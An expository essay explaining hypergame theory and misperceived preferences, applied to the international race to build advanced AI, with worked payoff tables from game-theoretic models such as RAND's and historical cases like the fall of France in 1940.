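# Hypergames and misperception in AI competition

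## Prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and hypergames

Hypergame theory extends game theory to conflicts in which the players understand the game differently. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Its standard models assume that every player knows who is taking part, what each of them can do and how each ranks the possible results. Real rivals seldom know all of this. A government may misjudge what another government wants, or overlook an available move, and then make a choice that would be sensible if its beliefs were correct.

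The idea matters for artificial intelligence because companies and states competing to build the most capable systems face a choice of this kind. Each can move more slowly and safely ("cooperate" in game theory) or faster and less safely ("defect"). One rival may believe that restraint is safe as long as the other side also holds back, while its competitor believes that racing is always the better choice. Analyzing this disagreement about which game they are in requires exact versions of the two games and a model that includes both.

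### Two games and one difference

Two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. There are four possible results, and a player's payoff is how much that player values the result. A player who defects while the other cooperates gets the temptation payoff, T. When both cooperate, each gets the reward, R. When both defect, each gets the punishment, P. A player who cooperates while the other defects gets the sucker's payoff, S. Only the order of the four payoffs matters for now, so the tables below rank them from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's rank first.

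In a prisoner's dilemma the order is T > R > P > S. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. If one confesses and implicates the other, who stays silent, the first goes free and the second serves a long sentence. If both confess, both serve moderate sentences, and if both stay silent, both serve short ones.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
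|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B cooperates, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way and, since the table is symmetric, for B as well. Both therefore defect and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of moves from which no player can gain by changing only their own move. *Hypergame Theory* (Kovach, Gibson and Lamont, 2015) uses the same ranks for a cyber arms race between two nations that can arm or disarm, where the only equilibrium is for both to arm.

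In a stag hunt, which economists also call an assurance game, the payoff order is R > T > P > S. The game is named after a story in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, but can each catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B cooperates, A does best to cooperate too, getting 4 instead of 3. If B defects, A does best to defect, getting 2 instead of 1. This game therefore has two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Both players prefer mutual cooperation, but a player who cooperates while the other defects gets the worst payoff in the table.

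The two orders differ only in the position of T relative to R. When a rival holds back, a player with the prisoner's dilemma order prefers to exploit it, while a player with the stag hunt order prefers to hold back too. Satellite photographs can't show which preference a player has. In a prisoner's dilemma, A does best to defect whatever it believes B will do, but in a stag hunt A's best move depends entirely on that belief. So if A has the stag hunt order but believes that B has the prisoner's dilemma order, A expects B to defect and defects in reply, even though A values mutual cooperation above every other result.

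### Perceived games and their levels

Peter Bennett introduced hypergames in *Toward a Theory of Hypergames* (1977) and developed them further in *Hypergames* (1980). He replaced the single game of standard game theory with a set of games, one for each player, each representing the conflict as that player sees it. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) formalize the idea in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*. Player A's perceived game consists of the players A thinks are involved, the options A thinks each has, and how A thinks each ranks the outcomes. A may overlook a move that B has, or include one that B lacks. Even if A has the options right, A may misjudge how B ranks the outcomes. Hypergame analysts usually work with rankings alone, because exact numerical values for the outcomes of a war or a treaty are hard to justify.

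Kovach and colleagues explain that a player can mistake an opponent's decisions for irrational ones when the opponent perceives a different game and is choosing correctly in it.

In 1988 Wang, Hipel and Fraser sorted hypergames into levels, according to whether the players see different games and who knows it. At level 0 both players see the same game, so the hypergame is an ordinary game. At level 1 they see different games and neither knows it, so each takes their own version as true and assumes the other sees it too. At level 2 at least one player knows that the games differ, and has a view of both the game and the game the other player thinks it is playing. Level 3 adds a player who knows that another player knows. *HYPANT*, Brumley's 2003 thesis on software for analysing hypergames, gives the number of games to track as the number of players raised to the power of the level, so two players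 have two games at level 1, four at level 2 and eight at level 3. Few analysts go beyond level 3. Trencsenyi and colleagues stop there partly because experiments suggest that people's strategic reasoning seldom goes deeper.

Knowing about a misperception does not by itself correct it. Suppose two players both have the stag hunt order, but B wrongly believes that A has the prisoner's dilemma order. At level 1, B defects and A may cooperate, which gives A its worst outcome. At level 2, A knows what B believes, predicts the defection and defects as well. This moves A's outcome from rank 1 to rank 2, but both players defect. A now has a reason to change B's mind, which would require another move, such as a promise B can check, that the two-by-two table does not contain.

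### Why a misunderstanding can last

The usual solution concept is the hypergame equilibrium, or hypergame Nash equilibrium. According to Trencsenyi and colleagues' account of Wang, Hipel and Fraser's 1988 paper, a combination of moves is a hypergame equilibrium at level 1 if it is a Nash equilibrium in every player's perceived game. At level 2, it must also be an equilibrium in each game that a player attributes to another. Brumley, however, reads the 1988 paper as allowing a hypergame equilibrium that is unstable for individual players, which fits poorly with this strict definition. Other writers use a looser test, which requires only that each player's move belong to some equilibrium of that player's own perceived game. From here on, "hypergame equilibrium" has the strict sense, because that is the useful one for asking whether a misunderstanding will persist.

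In *Preservation of Misperceptions*, Sasaki and Kijima explain how players' misperceptions can persist. Players have a motive to find out more, or to talk to the other side, when they see something their perceived game ruled out. If they see only what it predicted, they have no such motive, however wrong the game may be. At a hypergame equilibrium every player's prediction comes true, so the outcome can repeat indefinitely without correcting anyone's misperceptions.

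In one of their examples, the true game has the same ranks as the stag hunt table above, though they do not use that name. One player, A, wrongly believes that the other, B, likes mutual defection best and will defect whatever A does. B also wrongly believes that A likes mutual defection best, but correctly sees that A would answer cooperation with cooperation. The game A perceives therefore has one equilibrium, mutual defection, so A defects. The game B perceives has two equilibria, so B may cooperate or defect.

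If B cooperates, B gets the worst payoff, 1, and A has a reason to reconsider, having been sure that B would defect. If B defects, each player gets 2 when both could have had 4, but both predictions come true and nobody reconsiders. A therefore sees evidence of its mistake only if B is willing to accept the worst payoff, and B has no reason to think this is necessary because B does not know what A believes.

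Some mistaken beliefs are easier to discover. In another of Sasaki and Kijima's examples, a boy and a girl want to spend an evening together, he at the boxing and she at a concert. He wrongly thinks she has no interest in boxing, and she wrongly thinks he has no interest in the concert. Each therefore gives way, so he goes to the concert, she goes to the boxing, and both learn at once that something was wrong.

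They also prove that when players err only about each other's preferences, every outcome of the hypergame that is stable in their sense is a Nash equilibrium of the true game. Each player knows their own ranking, so a best reply in the game they perceive is also a best reply in the true game. In a race, this makes misplaced trust easier to detect than misplaced suspicion. If A trusts B and cooperates, but B in fact has prisoner's dilemma preferences, B defects, which harms A and reveals the error. If A instead suspects B without cause and defects, the resulting mutual defection is an equilibrium of the true game, a stag hunt, so the error can go undetected.

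Mutual defection is an equilibrium of every perceived game that combines prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt preferences, because a player with either ranks P above S and so does best by defecting against a defector. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of both perceived games only if each player ranks R above T and believes the other does too. If both do rank R above T, one player's false belief that the other doesn't is enough to remove this equilibrium from that player's perceived game. All of this assumes that each side sees the other's move correctly, which is a generous assumption in an actual arms race.

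### The fall of France in 1940

Mistakes about options have different effects. The classic example is Germany's defeat of France, which Bennett and Malcolm Dando analysed as a hypergame in 1979. In their reconstruction, the French High Command thought Germany could attack either at the Maginot Line, the fortifications on the Franco-German border, or through Belgium in the north. It dismissed an attack through the Ardennes, the wooded hills between the two, because it thought the terrain too difficult. French planners therefore saw two choices, to reinforce the Maginot Line or to reinforce the north. German planners saw that they could also attack through the Ardennes, and that France could respond with a counter-attack there.

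Trencsenyi (2025) restates the study in *Hypergame Rationalisability* with the payoffs below, listing Germany's first. Higher payoffs are better, and each pair adds up to 5 because the analysts assume that any gain for one side was an equal loss for the other.

| Germany's move | France reinforces the Maginot Line | France reinforces the north | France counter-attacks in the Ardennes |
|---|---|---|---|
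| **Attack the Maginot Line** | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| **Attack in the north** | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| **Attack through the Ardennes** | 3, 2 | 5, 0 | 2, 3 |

France saw only the four cells at the top left. There, attacking in the north is better for Germany whatever France does, with a payoff of 4 instead of 1 or 3 instead of 2, depending on France's choice. France's best reply is to reinforce the north, which yields 2 instead of 1. The predicted outcome was therefore a German attack on a reinforced northern front, with payoffs of 3 for Germany and 2 for France. Brumley reports that Bennett and Dando concluded that game theory gave no grounds to fault the French plan, because it covered every attack that France thought possible.

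The actual outcome was an attack through the Ardennes against an army that had gone north, worth 5 to Germany and 0 to France. German forces crossed the river Meuse, and according to Cranfield University's *The Art of Organisational Resilience*, the crossing triggered the collapse of the Allied armies. Hypergame theorists call this a strategic surprise, an outcome that a player's perceived game does not contain. France's perceived game left out the Ardennes attack altogether, rather than including it as an unlikely outcome.

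The full table also shows that the Ardennes option was useful to Germany only while France overlooked it. Had both sides seen all nine cells, the only equilibrium would have been a German attack in the north with France ready to counter-attack in the Ardennes, with payoffs of 3 and 2, the same as France had expected. Even with France unaware of the option, attacking through the Ardennes was not always Germany's best choice. Against a reinforced Maginot Line, the northern attack gives Germany a higher payoff, 4 against 3, so German planners needed to know, or guess with confidence, that the French would go north. Bennett and Dando supposed that the planners had intelligence to that effect. This makes the case a level-2 hypergame, in which Germany knew that the two sides saw the game differently and France did not.

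The numbers deserve some caution because analysts chose them knowing how the campaign ended, and ranking the middle cells differently would change the German reasoning. The model also assumes that the French staff had ruled out the Ardennes. It explains why a competent staff could then choose a disastrous plan, but not why they had done so.

The D-Day landings of 1944 offer a contrast, in an analysis that Brumley takes from Fraser, Hipel and Takahashi. Both sides knew that the Allies could land at Normandy or Calais and that Germany could defend either. The Allies misled Germany about their preferences. They let it be known that they were buying maps of the Calais region, and they led German commanders to regard Normandy as a feint. Germany defended Calais, which would have been the right choice if the Allies' preferences had been what Germany believed.

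In an AI race, each side knows that its rival can speed up or hold back, but it can badly misjudge how the rival ranks the outcomes, especially whether the rival would still race if it were sure that nobody else was racing. This error is called misperceived preferences, and it makes an AI race more like D-Day than like 1940. Unlike the deception of 1944, the error can arise without anyone intending it. It also differs from the error of 1940 because there may be no event like the Meuse crossing to end it.

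### Recent formal work

Hypergame theory has remained a small field. Early studies applied it to past wars, treaties and commercial disputes. *Aristotle's fallacy* (Giesen and Bennett, 1979), for instance, used it to analyse decisions in the oil shipping business. In 1981, Bennett and others tried to apply it to a crisis in the shipping industry as it unfolded, but such attempts were rare.

Trencsenyi and colleagues have surveyed later work on hypergames. The revised survey narrows 380 search results, collected up to April 2026, to 49 studies in which a hypergame informs an agent's decisions, whether the agent is a simulated attacker, a robot or a language model. Cybersecurity is by far the most common field, because network defenders want to plant decoys and so need to model an intruder's false beliefs. The rest fall under robotics, social simulation, communications, multi-agent systems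 and game theory itself. About 27 of the 49 include an experiment or a working application, and the others are theoretical.

Eleven of the studies, all in cybersecurity, use a variant called the hypergame normal form, which Russell Vane developed for military planning. It models the game from one player's point of view. The player assigns probabilities to the different ways the opponent may be reasoning and uses them to calculate a plan's expected payoff. The plan's value is (1 − g) times that expected payoff plus g times its worst-case payoff, where g is the chance that the opponent has seen through the plan. Suppose a clever plan is worth 10 if the player has read the opponent correctly and 2 if not, while a safe plan is worth 5 regardless. The clever plan's value is then 10 − 8g, so the player should switch to the safe plan once g exceeds 5/8.

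In their survey, Trencsenyi and colleagues find no common formal language for hypergames, no general simulation platform, and only a handful of studies that involve large language models. They excluded 74 papers that used hypergames only to analyse a conflict from outside. Those papers are the closest to the study of wars and arms races, so the survey is good evidence of how engineers use the theory but provides little evidence of how well it explains history.

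To explain a historical event such as the fall of France, an analyst has to work back from what the players did to what they believed. In a December 2025 paper, Trencsenyi describes a procedure for this, which he calls hypergame rationalisation. The input is a base game and the pair of moves the players made. A logic program generates every perceived game in which each move could appear, discards those in which the moves fail an equilibrium test, and assembles the rest into hypergames. The output is a list of the belief structures under which the observed behaviour was rational. For the fall of France, with the payoffs held fixed and only the perceived options free to vary, the program finds one structure, in which France sees two German attacks and Germany sees France going north. This matches Bennett and Dando's own solution.

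His other example is mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, which the standard theory cannot explain. Trencsenyi lets each player have any of four social attitudes, which he takes from the sociologist T. Burns, and each attitude has its own ranking:

- self-interested: T > R > P > S
- altruistic: S > R > P > T
- hostile: T > P > R > S
- cooperative: R > T > P > S

A perceived game combines a player's own attitude with the attitude they attribute to the other player. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if both attitudes rank R above T, as the altruistic and cooperative attitudes do. Four perceived games meet this condition, and each player may hold any of them, so there are 16 such hypergames at level 2. If each player assumes that the other shares their attitude, two perceived games and four hypergames remain.

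The cooperative ranking is the same as the stag hunt order. So the program's explanation for cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is that, given how the players valued the outcomes, they were not in one. This fairly describes the situation of an outside analyst who has written down the payoffs in money or military advantage and has to allow that the players also cared about something else, though some readers will think the explanation a cheat.

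Trencsenyi does not run the case of mutual defection, but his rule is easy to apply to it by hand. Mutual defection is an equilibrium if both attitudes in a perceived game put P above S, and three of the four attitudes do. That gives nine perceived games for each player and 81 of the 256 possible hypergames, against 16 for mutual cooperation. These counts don't measure probability, since some attitudes are surely more common than others, but they show that a race reveals little about the rivals' attitudes and perceptions. The 81 include pairs of self-interested rivals who understand each other perfectly and pairs of cooperative rivals who each mistake the other for self-interested. Both kinds of pair make the same moves, so only other evidence, such as what each side's leaders wrote and said in private, can tell them apart.

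## Models of the AGI race, and what happens when rivals fill them in differently

Most formal models of the AI race concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most or all of the cognitive work that humans do. The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt require only a ranking of outcomes, but AGI race models use estimates of what it is worth to build AGI first, how much harm a hurried attempt could do, and how far a slower pace would set a country back. These estimates determine which game the model describes. Two governments may draw different estimates from the same evidence and therefore see the race as different games.

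### The RAND model

In a 2025 RAND paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon set out a simple model of two countries racing to build AGI. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects risk. The model assumes that exactly one of them will build AGI. That country gets the first-mover payoff, A, which covers the economic, political and military benefits of being first. The other gets the second-mover payoff, B, from adopting its rival's AGI.

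If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still arrives first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both are worse off by an amount c, which represents catastrophes such as the misuse of AGI to make weapons, the loss of control over it, or a war between great powers.

If the rival holds back, accelerating raises a country's chance of arriving first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This increase is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), the speed gain, but accelerating also brings on the otherwise avoided cost c. If the rival accelerates, both countries bear c either way, and accelerating too raises the country's chance from x to 0.5, which is again worth the speed gain. Acceleration is therefore always the best reply to acceleration, but it is the best reply to restraint only if the speed gain exceeds c. In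 that case the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c exceeds the speed gain, the payoffs fall in the stag hunt order, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

When both countries accelerate, their speed gains cancel out. Each still has the same even chance of arriving first as if both had held back, but each is worse off by exactly c.

All this assumes that both countries perceive the benefits and risks in the same way. Abraham and colleagues list "differing perceptions" among the model's limitations and note that they would change the payoffs and choices, but don't analyze them further. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) build a more detailed model, but they also leave the case where each side has its own belief about the cost of losing control to future work.

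### Two estimates of the danger

Neither paper works out what happens when the two sides disagree. The following calculation uses RAND's formulas with numbers made up for illustration. Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3, so the speed gain is 0.2 × 80, or 16. One government puts c at 10 and the other at 30.

| Outcome, for one country | Formula | If c is 10 | If c is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It accelerates, the rival holds back (T) | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 66 | 46 |
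| Both hold back (R) | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
| Both accelerate (P) | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 30 |
| It holds back, the rival accelerates (S) | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 34 | 14 |

The government that estimates the harm from hurrying at 10 has the prisoner's dilemma payoff order, T > R > P > S, while the one that estimates it at 30 has the stag hunt order, R > T > P > S. They agree on the prizes and the odds of winning them, and disagree only about how dangerous it is to hurry.

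A government in the stag hunt still has to estimate the probability q that its rival will hold back. Holding back is worth 60q + 14(1 − q), and accelerating is worth 46q + 30(1 − q). The two are equal when q is 16/30, or about 0.53, so the government should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least slightly more likely than not to do the same. In general, the threshold is the speed gain divided by c, or (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c.

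If c is smaller than the speed gain, this ratio is above 1 and no degree of confidence is enough for the government to hold back, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With c at 17, just above the speed gain, the game is a stag hunt, but the government still needs 94 percent confidence before it holds back. With c at 100, it needs only 16 percent.

A government may also be less sure that a rival will hold back than that it wants to. Suppose the government's mistrust, the probability it gives to the rival being one that defects whatever happens, is 0.3. It then thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the rival also sees a stag hunt. But such a rival has doubts of its own, and if it overcomes them 70 percent of the time, the chance of restraint is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. That is below the 0.53 the government needs to hold back, so it accelerates, even though it thinks the rival probably prefers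 mutual restraint too.

Rivals who agree about the danger can still see different games. If c stays at 10 but a government thinks second place is worth 60 instead of 20, its speed gain falls to 8 and it sees a stag hunt. The same happens if B stays at 20 and the government thinks a slower country would still arrive first 40 percent of the time. To tell which game a rival sees, one would therefore need to know how badly it thinks of coming second as well as how much it fears AI.

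The idea that perceptions determine the game predates RAND's model. Ehrik Aldana's essay *A Theory of International AI Coordination*, published in the *Yale Review of International Studies* in 2018, multiplies each actor's perceived benefits and harms from AI by the probabilities the actor assigns to them. Depending on the numbers, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, a game of chicken or a deadlock, in which both sides prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Aldana wanted to identify the game because the remedies differ. He would put resources into enforcing an agreement in a prisoner's dilemma, and into persuading the rival of one's peaceful intent in a stag hunt.

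Aldana's essay makes stag hunts look safer than they are by mistakenly calling cooperation the dominant strategy, meaning the best move whatever the other side does. Cooperation is dominant in his numerical example, where Actor A loses 4.91 by cooperating with a defector and 10.1 by defecting against one. But that example isn't a stag hunt, because in a stag hunt an actor who expects the other side to defect does better by defecting too.

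Aldana came close to modeling a hypergame. He gave each actor separate beliefs about its own chances and the other's, but assumed that each knew the other's preferences perfectly.

### Three ways to misjudge a rival

Without that assumption, the two sides can go wrong in three ways. Suppose two countries, North and South, each value the outcomes using their own estimate of c.

In **false trust**, North estimates c at 30 and South estimates it at 10, but North believes South's estimate is also 30. North holds back and expects 60. South accelerates, as it would have whatever it believed about North, and gets 66 by its own estimate, while North gets 14. North immediately discovers its mistake and accelerates too. From then on, North gets 30 and South gets 50.

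South may have made a mistake as well. The loss falls on both countries, so insofar as their differing estimates of it concern a fact, at least one is wrong. If the true figure is 30, South got a payoff of 46 by accelerating, less than the 60 it could have had by holding back. Good evidence about the dangers of haste could change South's ranking as well as North's opinion of South. Such evidence would have less effect if the two governments agreed on the facts and South simply minded a disaster less.

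**Mutual false suspicion** can arise without any disagreement about AI. North and South both put c at 30, but each wrongly believes that the other puts it at 10. Each expects the other to accelerate, so both accelerate and get 30 when they could have had 60 each. Both predictions come true, so this is a hypergame equilibrium and the mistake can last.

In **one-sided false suspicion**, both countries again put c at 30, but only South misjudges its rival. North holds back, expecting South to do the same. South accelerates because it expects North to. North expected 60 but gets 14, and South expected 30 but gets 46.

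South should learn more from its surprise than North does. A country in a prisoner's dilemma would not have held back, so North's restraint shows that South was wrong about it. If South draws that conclusion and slows down, both get 60. But North has just watched a country it trusted accelerate, and it can't tell whether South is exploiting it or afraid of it. If North decides that South is exploiting it and accelerates, both get 30. Each country then falsely suspects the other, and North's acceleration appears to confirm South's original suspicion.

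| Mismatch | First moves | First payoffs (North, South) | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| False trust | North holds back, South accelerates | 14, 66 | Both accelerate: 30, 50 |
| Mutual false suspicion | Both accelerate | 30, 30 | Both accelerate: 30, 30 |
| One-sided false suspicion | North holds back, South accelerates | 14, 46 | 60, 60 if South reacts first; 30, 30 if North does |

The last case depends on who reacts first, and the incentives are nearly balanced. North loses 16 each round it keeps holding back, and South forgoes 14 each round it fails to join. But South has the harder inference to make, because it has to believe that North chose restraint, when North might have lacked the chips to go faster or might be accelerating in secret. This assumes that each side sees the other's moves correctly. A misread move can start the same slide even if neither side began with a false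 belief.

### Why the moves do not reveal the game

All three mismatches can lead both countries to accelerate, as a real prisoner's dilemma does, so an observer cannot tell from the pace of the two programmes which game the countries are in.

Suppose North is accelerating and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that South would accelerate whatever North did. North then sees South accelerate. South would do this if it had prisoner's dilemma payoffs, but also if it had stag hunt payoffs, because accelerating is then its best reply to North's acceleration. The observation was equally likely either way, so North's estimate should stay at 40 percent.

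Now suppose North overlooks the effect of its own programme and thinks a peaceable South would have accelerated only half the time. By Bayes' rule, North's mistrust rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.57. At c = 30, a country can hold back only while its mistrust is below about 0.47, so North can no longer hold back, even though South's acceleration should not have changed its mistrust.

North can learn from South's moves only if it holds back first and sees how South responds. North estimates that holding back would lower its payoff from 30 to 14 points a round. Even then the test is imperfect, because South will keep accelerating if it doesn't notice the restraint or doesn't believe in it.

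Diplomacy is an imperfect way to tell whether a rival government is in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. A government in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers mutual restraint to mutual acceleration, by 60 to 50 in the table, so it too would sign an agreement. It would differ from a government in a stag hunt only in what it did when it could cheat unseen. Refusing inspection is also ambiguous, because a government that sincerely wants both sides to stop may still have secrets to protect. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), drawing on a study of arms control by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explains that an inspection that proves compliance can also expose military secrets.

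If inspection works, though, the question matters much less. When the other side will detect cheating and respond in time, a government in a prisoner's dilemma is in effect choosing between 60 and 50, and it prefers 60.

### The case that it really is a prisoner's dilemma

The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if a country would accelerate even when certain that its rival would not. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the argument for racing before they attack it. In their version, the argument assumes that AGI is feasible soon; that whoever controls it while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world; that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage; and that some other actor is already racing or likely to start. They model this view as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country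 gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone.

They add other arguments that proponents use, which are easy to put in RAND's terms. If safety research requires highly capable systems to study, slowing down adds little safety, so the c that a country can avoid by holding back is small. If AI systems begin to speed up AI research, a small lead may grow into an overwhelming one. That raises A − B and lowers x, and both changes increase the speed gain.

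The fourth assumption, that rivals are racing, is odd alongside the others. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country should race whether or not anybody else does, so an argument for racing doesn't need this assumption. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that if other actors are not planning to build AGI quickly, there is no urgent need to race. A proponent of racing who accepts this is describing a stag hunt and suspects that the rival will not cooperate.

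*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a purer version of the prisoner's dilemma. A state's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a rivalry coefficient. Safety work slows capability growth, so a state that slows down unilaterally loses security whatever its rival does. The paper's justification is that defeat by a stronger rival is an immediate danger, while misaligned AI is a future one.

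The conclusion depends heavily on the formula's omission of catastrophe from the states' preferences, which makes racing the best move by construction. If ψ is below 1, both states are more secure by this measure when both race than when both hold back, which is a deadlock. The formula gives a prisoner's dilemma only if each state minds its rival's gains more than it values its own. The formula may still accurately describe how governments think. A government that gives future dangers little weight has a low perceived c, and its choice depends on the payoffs it perceives.

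*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes catastrophe in its model. The country that deploys AGI first gets nearly the whole prize if the system is aligned, but a global catastrophe follows if it is not. Because the catastrophe would be global, a country that expects its rival to deploy anyway cannot escape the danger by waiting. *Nuclear fallacy*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies similar reasoning to Washington and Beijing. It argues that both understand the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first.

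That may be a fair description, but it does not establish a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, a country with high mistrust also accelerates because it fears the other side will get there first. The commentary would need to show that Washington would press on even if it knew Beijing had stopped, and vice versa.

With RAND's numbers, even the government that puts c at 30 could face a real prisoner's dilemma. If slowing down cut its chance of arriving first to one in ten, the speed gain would be 0.4 × 80, or 32, and it would accelerate against a rival that had stopped. But that chance, x, cannot fall below zero, so the speed gain can never exceed half of A − B. Once c, the expected loss from a catastrophe, is more than that, the game is a stag hunt, however fast an accelerating country could go. Within this model, then, calling the race a prisoner's dilemma means believing that haste is fairly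 safe or that coming second would be far worse than coming first.

### What it would mean to hold back

Katzke and Futerman argue that that second belief undermines the case for racing. They grant the racers' assumptions that superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about survival. But if a superintelligence project threatened to disarm every other country, rivals that understood this would have reason to attack or sabotage it first. A system able to overwhelm any army would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it, and the sudden jump in capability needed for a decisive lead would leave them little time to learn how to control it. Even under control, it would give whoever held it power over their own government.

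In RAND's terms, the beliefs that make A − B large also make c large. Abraham and colleagues treat the two as independent and list a link between them as a complication for later work. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, their name for a stag hunt.

Their payoff table gives each side 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the payoffs are 2 and 0. The table matches their description only if the defector gets the 2, which means reading the column player's payoff first. Read in the usual way, the table makes cooperation the best choice whatever the other side does. On the intended reading, a state loses 8 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by cooperating with a defector, so cooperation is the better choice if the state is more than 1/9 (about 11 percent) confident that the other side will cooperate. They don't give this figure, but they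 use the same reasoning to argue that verification could be far from perfect and still support a treaty.

They also give an example in which a state races anyway. The United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10 percent chance of losing control. It thinks that if it refrains, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it regards as being as bad as losing control, so it builds. If it put the Chinese probability at 5 percent, it would refrain. Its decision therefore depends on a belief about its rival that could be false.

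*The Manhattan Trap* is weakest in assuming that both states are informed and see the dangers. If only one does, and acts on the conclusion, the result is false trust. The argument also applies to states that want to survive. A government that wanted supremacy for its own sake would value A more highly, and could be in a prisoner's dilemma even if it fully understood all three dangers.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from how modellers define restraint. In RAND's model, somebody builds AGI in any case, and restraint makes it arrive more safely. Suppose instead that if both countries hold back, nobody builds it and each gets 0. A country that builds alone either gains W or, with probability P(doom), fails and causes everyone a loss of |D|. Building alone is then worse than mutual restraint if P(doom) is greater than W/(W + |D|). At that threshold the game changes from a prisoner's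 dilemma to a stag hunt. The threshold is 50 percent if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

This formula does not include the payoff for losing the race. If restraint means not building, a country cannot lose to a rival that holds back, so fear of losing cannot create a prisoner's dilemma. It can still prevent cooperation in a stag hunt, where each country holds back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. With a P(doom) of 20 percent, W of 1 and |D| of 9, if losing is as bad as winning is good, a country needs 44 percent confidence in its rival's restraint before it holds back. If losing is five times as bad, it needs 71 percent.

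Roussel and colleagues take a third view. In their model a pause means full safety precautions, and one side still wins in the end. A state that races has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, a figure they derive from surveys of AI researchers. Evenly matched states then find themselves in one of three situations, depending on C, the cost of losing control relative to the value of winning safely:

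- At a low C the only stable outcome is a race, which they call Preemption.
- At a middling C both a mutual race and a mutual pause are stable, which they call Trust.
- At a high C each state pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony.

With a winner-takes-all prize and the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they plot, their formulas put the borders for an even race at about 1.6 and 8.9. If restraint instead means that nobody builds, a 15 percent risk makes the game a stag hunt only if doom is at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. The corresponding border in their model is lower, at 1.6, because a mutual pause still leaves each side an even chance of winning safely, which is worth half the prize. The same fear of catastrophe can therefore lead to either game, depending on whether a pause means giving up the technology or developing it more slowly.

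In their model, rivals' incentives can also differ without either side misperceiving anything. If the frontrunner would win 80 percent of the time at equal speeds, it would match a pause at almost any C, while the laggard would do so only if C is above about 3.1. At a C of 2, the frontrunner would match a pause and the laggard would exploit one, although they agree about every fact. A frontrunner that assumed its rival saw the game as it did would therefore trust the laggard wrongly. A laggard that races is not necessarily reckless about safety.

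RAND's model has no equivalent of Safe Harmony because a single accelerating country is enough to bring on the whole of c, so a country never gains by holding back alone. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger comes from the winner, so a state that pauses and still wins makes the world safer. Abraham and colleagues do allow that two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one. If a government put c at 10 when one country accelerates and 30 when both do, its payoffs would be 66 for accelerating alone, 60 for mutual restraint, 34 for holding back against a racing rival, and 30 for mutual acceleration. This is the game of chicken, where the best reply to acceleration is to give way. Suspicion would then have the opposite effect, because two countries that each believed the other would race regardless would both hold back.

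Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the safety institutes that followed. This is better evidence of what the public and scientists think than of what the few people who would decide whether to race think. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence. Both points bear on the claim that a moratorium is becoming more likely, though they don't affect the algebra.

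### Repeated choices and sabotage

The calculations so far assume that each country chooses once, but in practice countries could watch each other and change course. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, the countries collect returns from ordinary progress in AI. One way to sustain cooperation is a "grim trigger" strategy, in which both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently.

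If interim returns are the same at either pace, an assumption they do not make, their condition for cooperation reduces to c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B), where 1 − p is the chance that AGI arrives in any one round. The cheater gains from its speed only if AGI arrives before the other side responds. A government that puts c at 10 is in a prisoner's dilemma if the game is played once, but in the repeated game it can keep to an agreement as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a single round is below 10/16, or 62.5 percent. A round lasts as long as it takes to notice cheating and respond, so faster detection makes cooperation easier to sustain, as does a greater fear of catastrophe.

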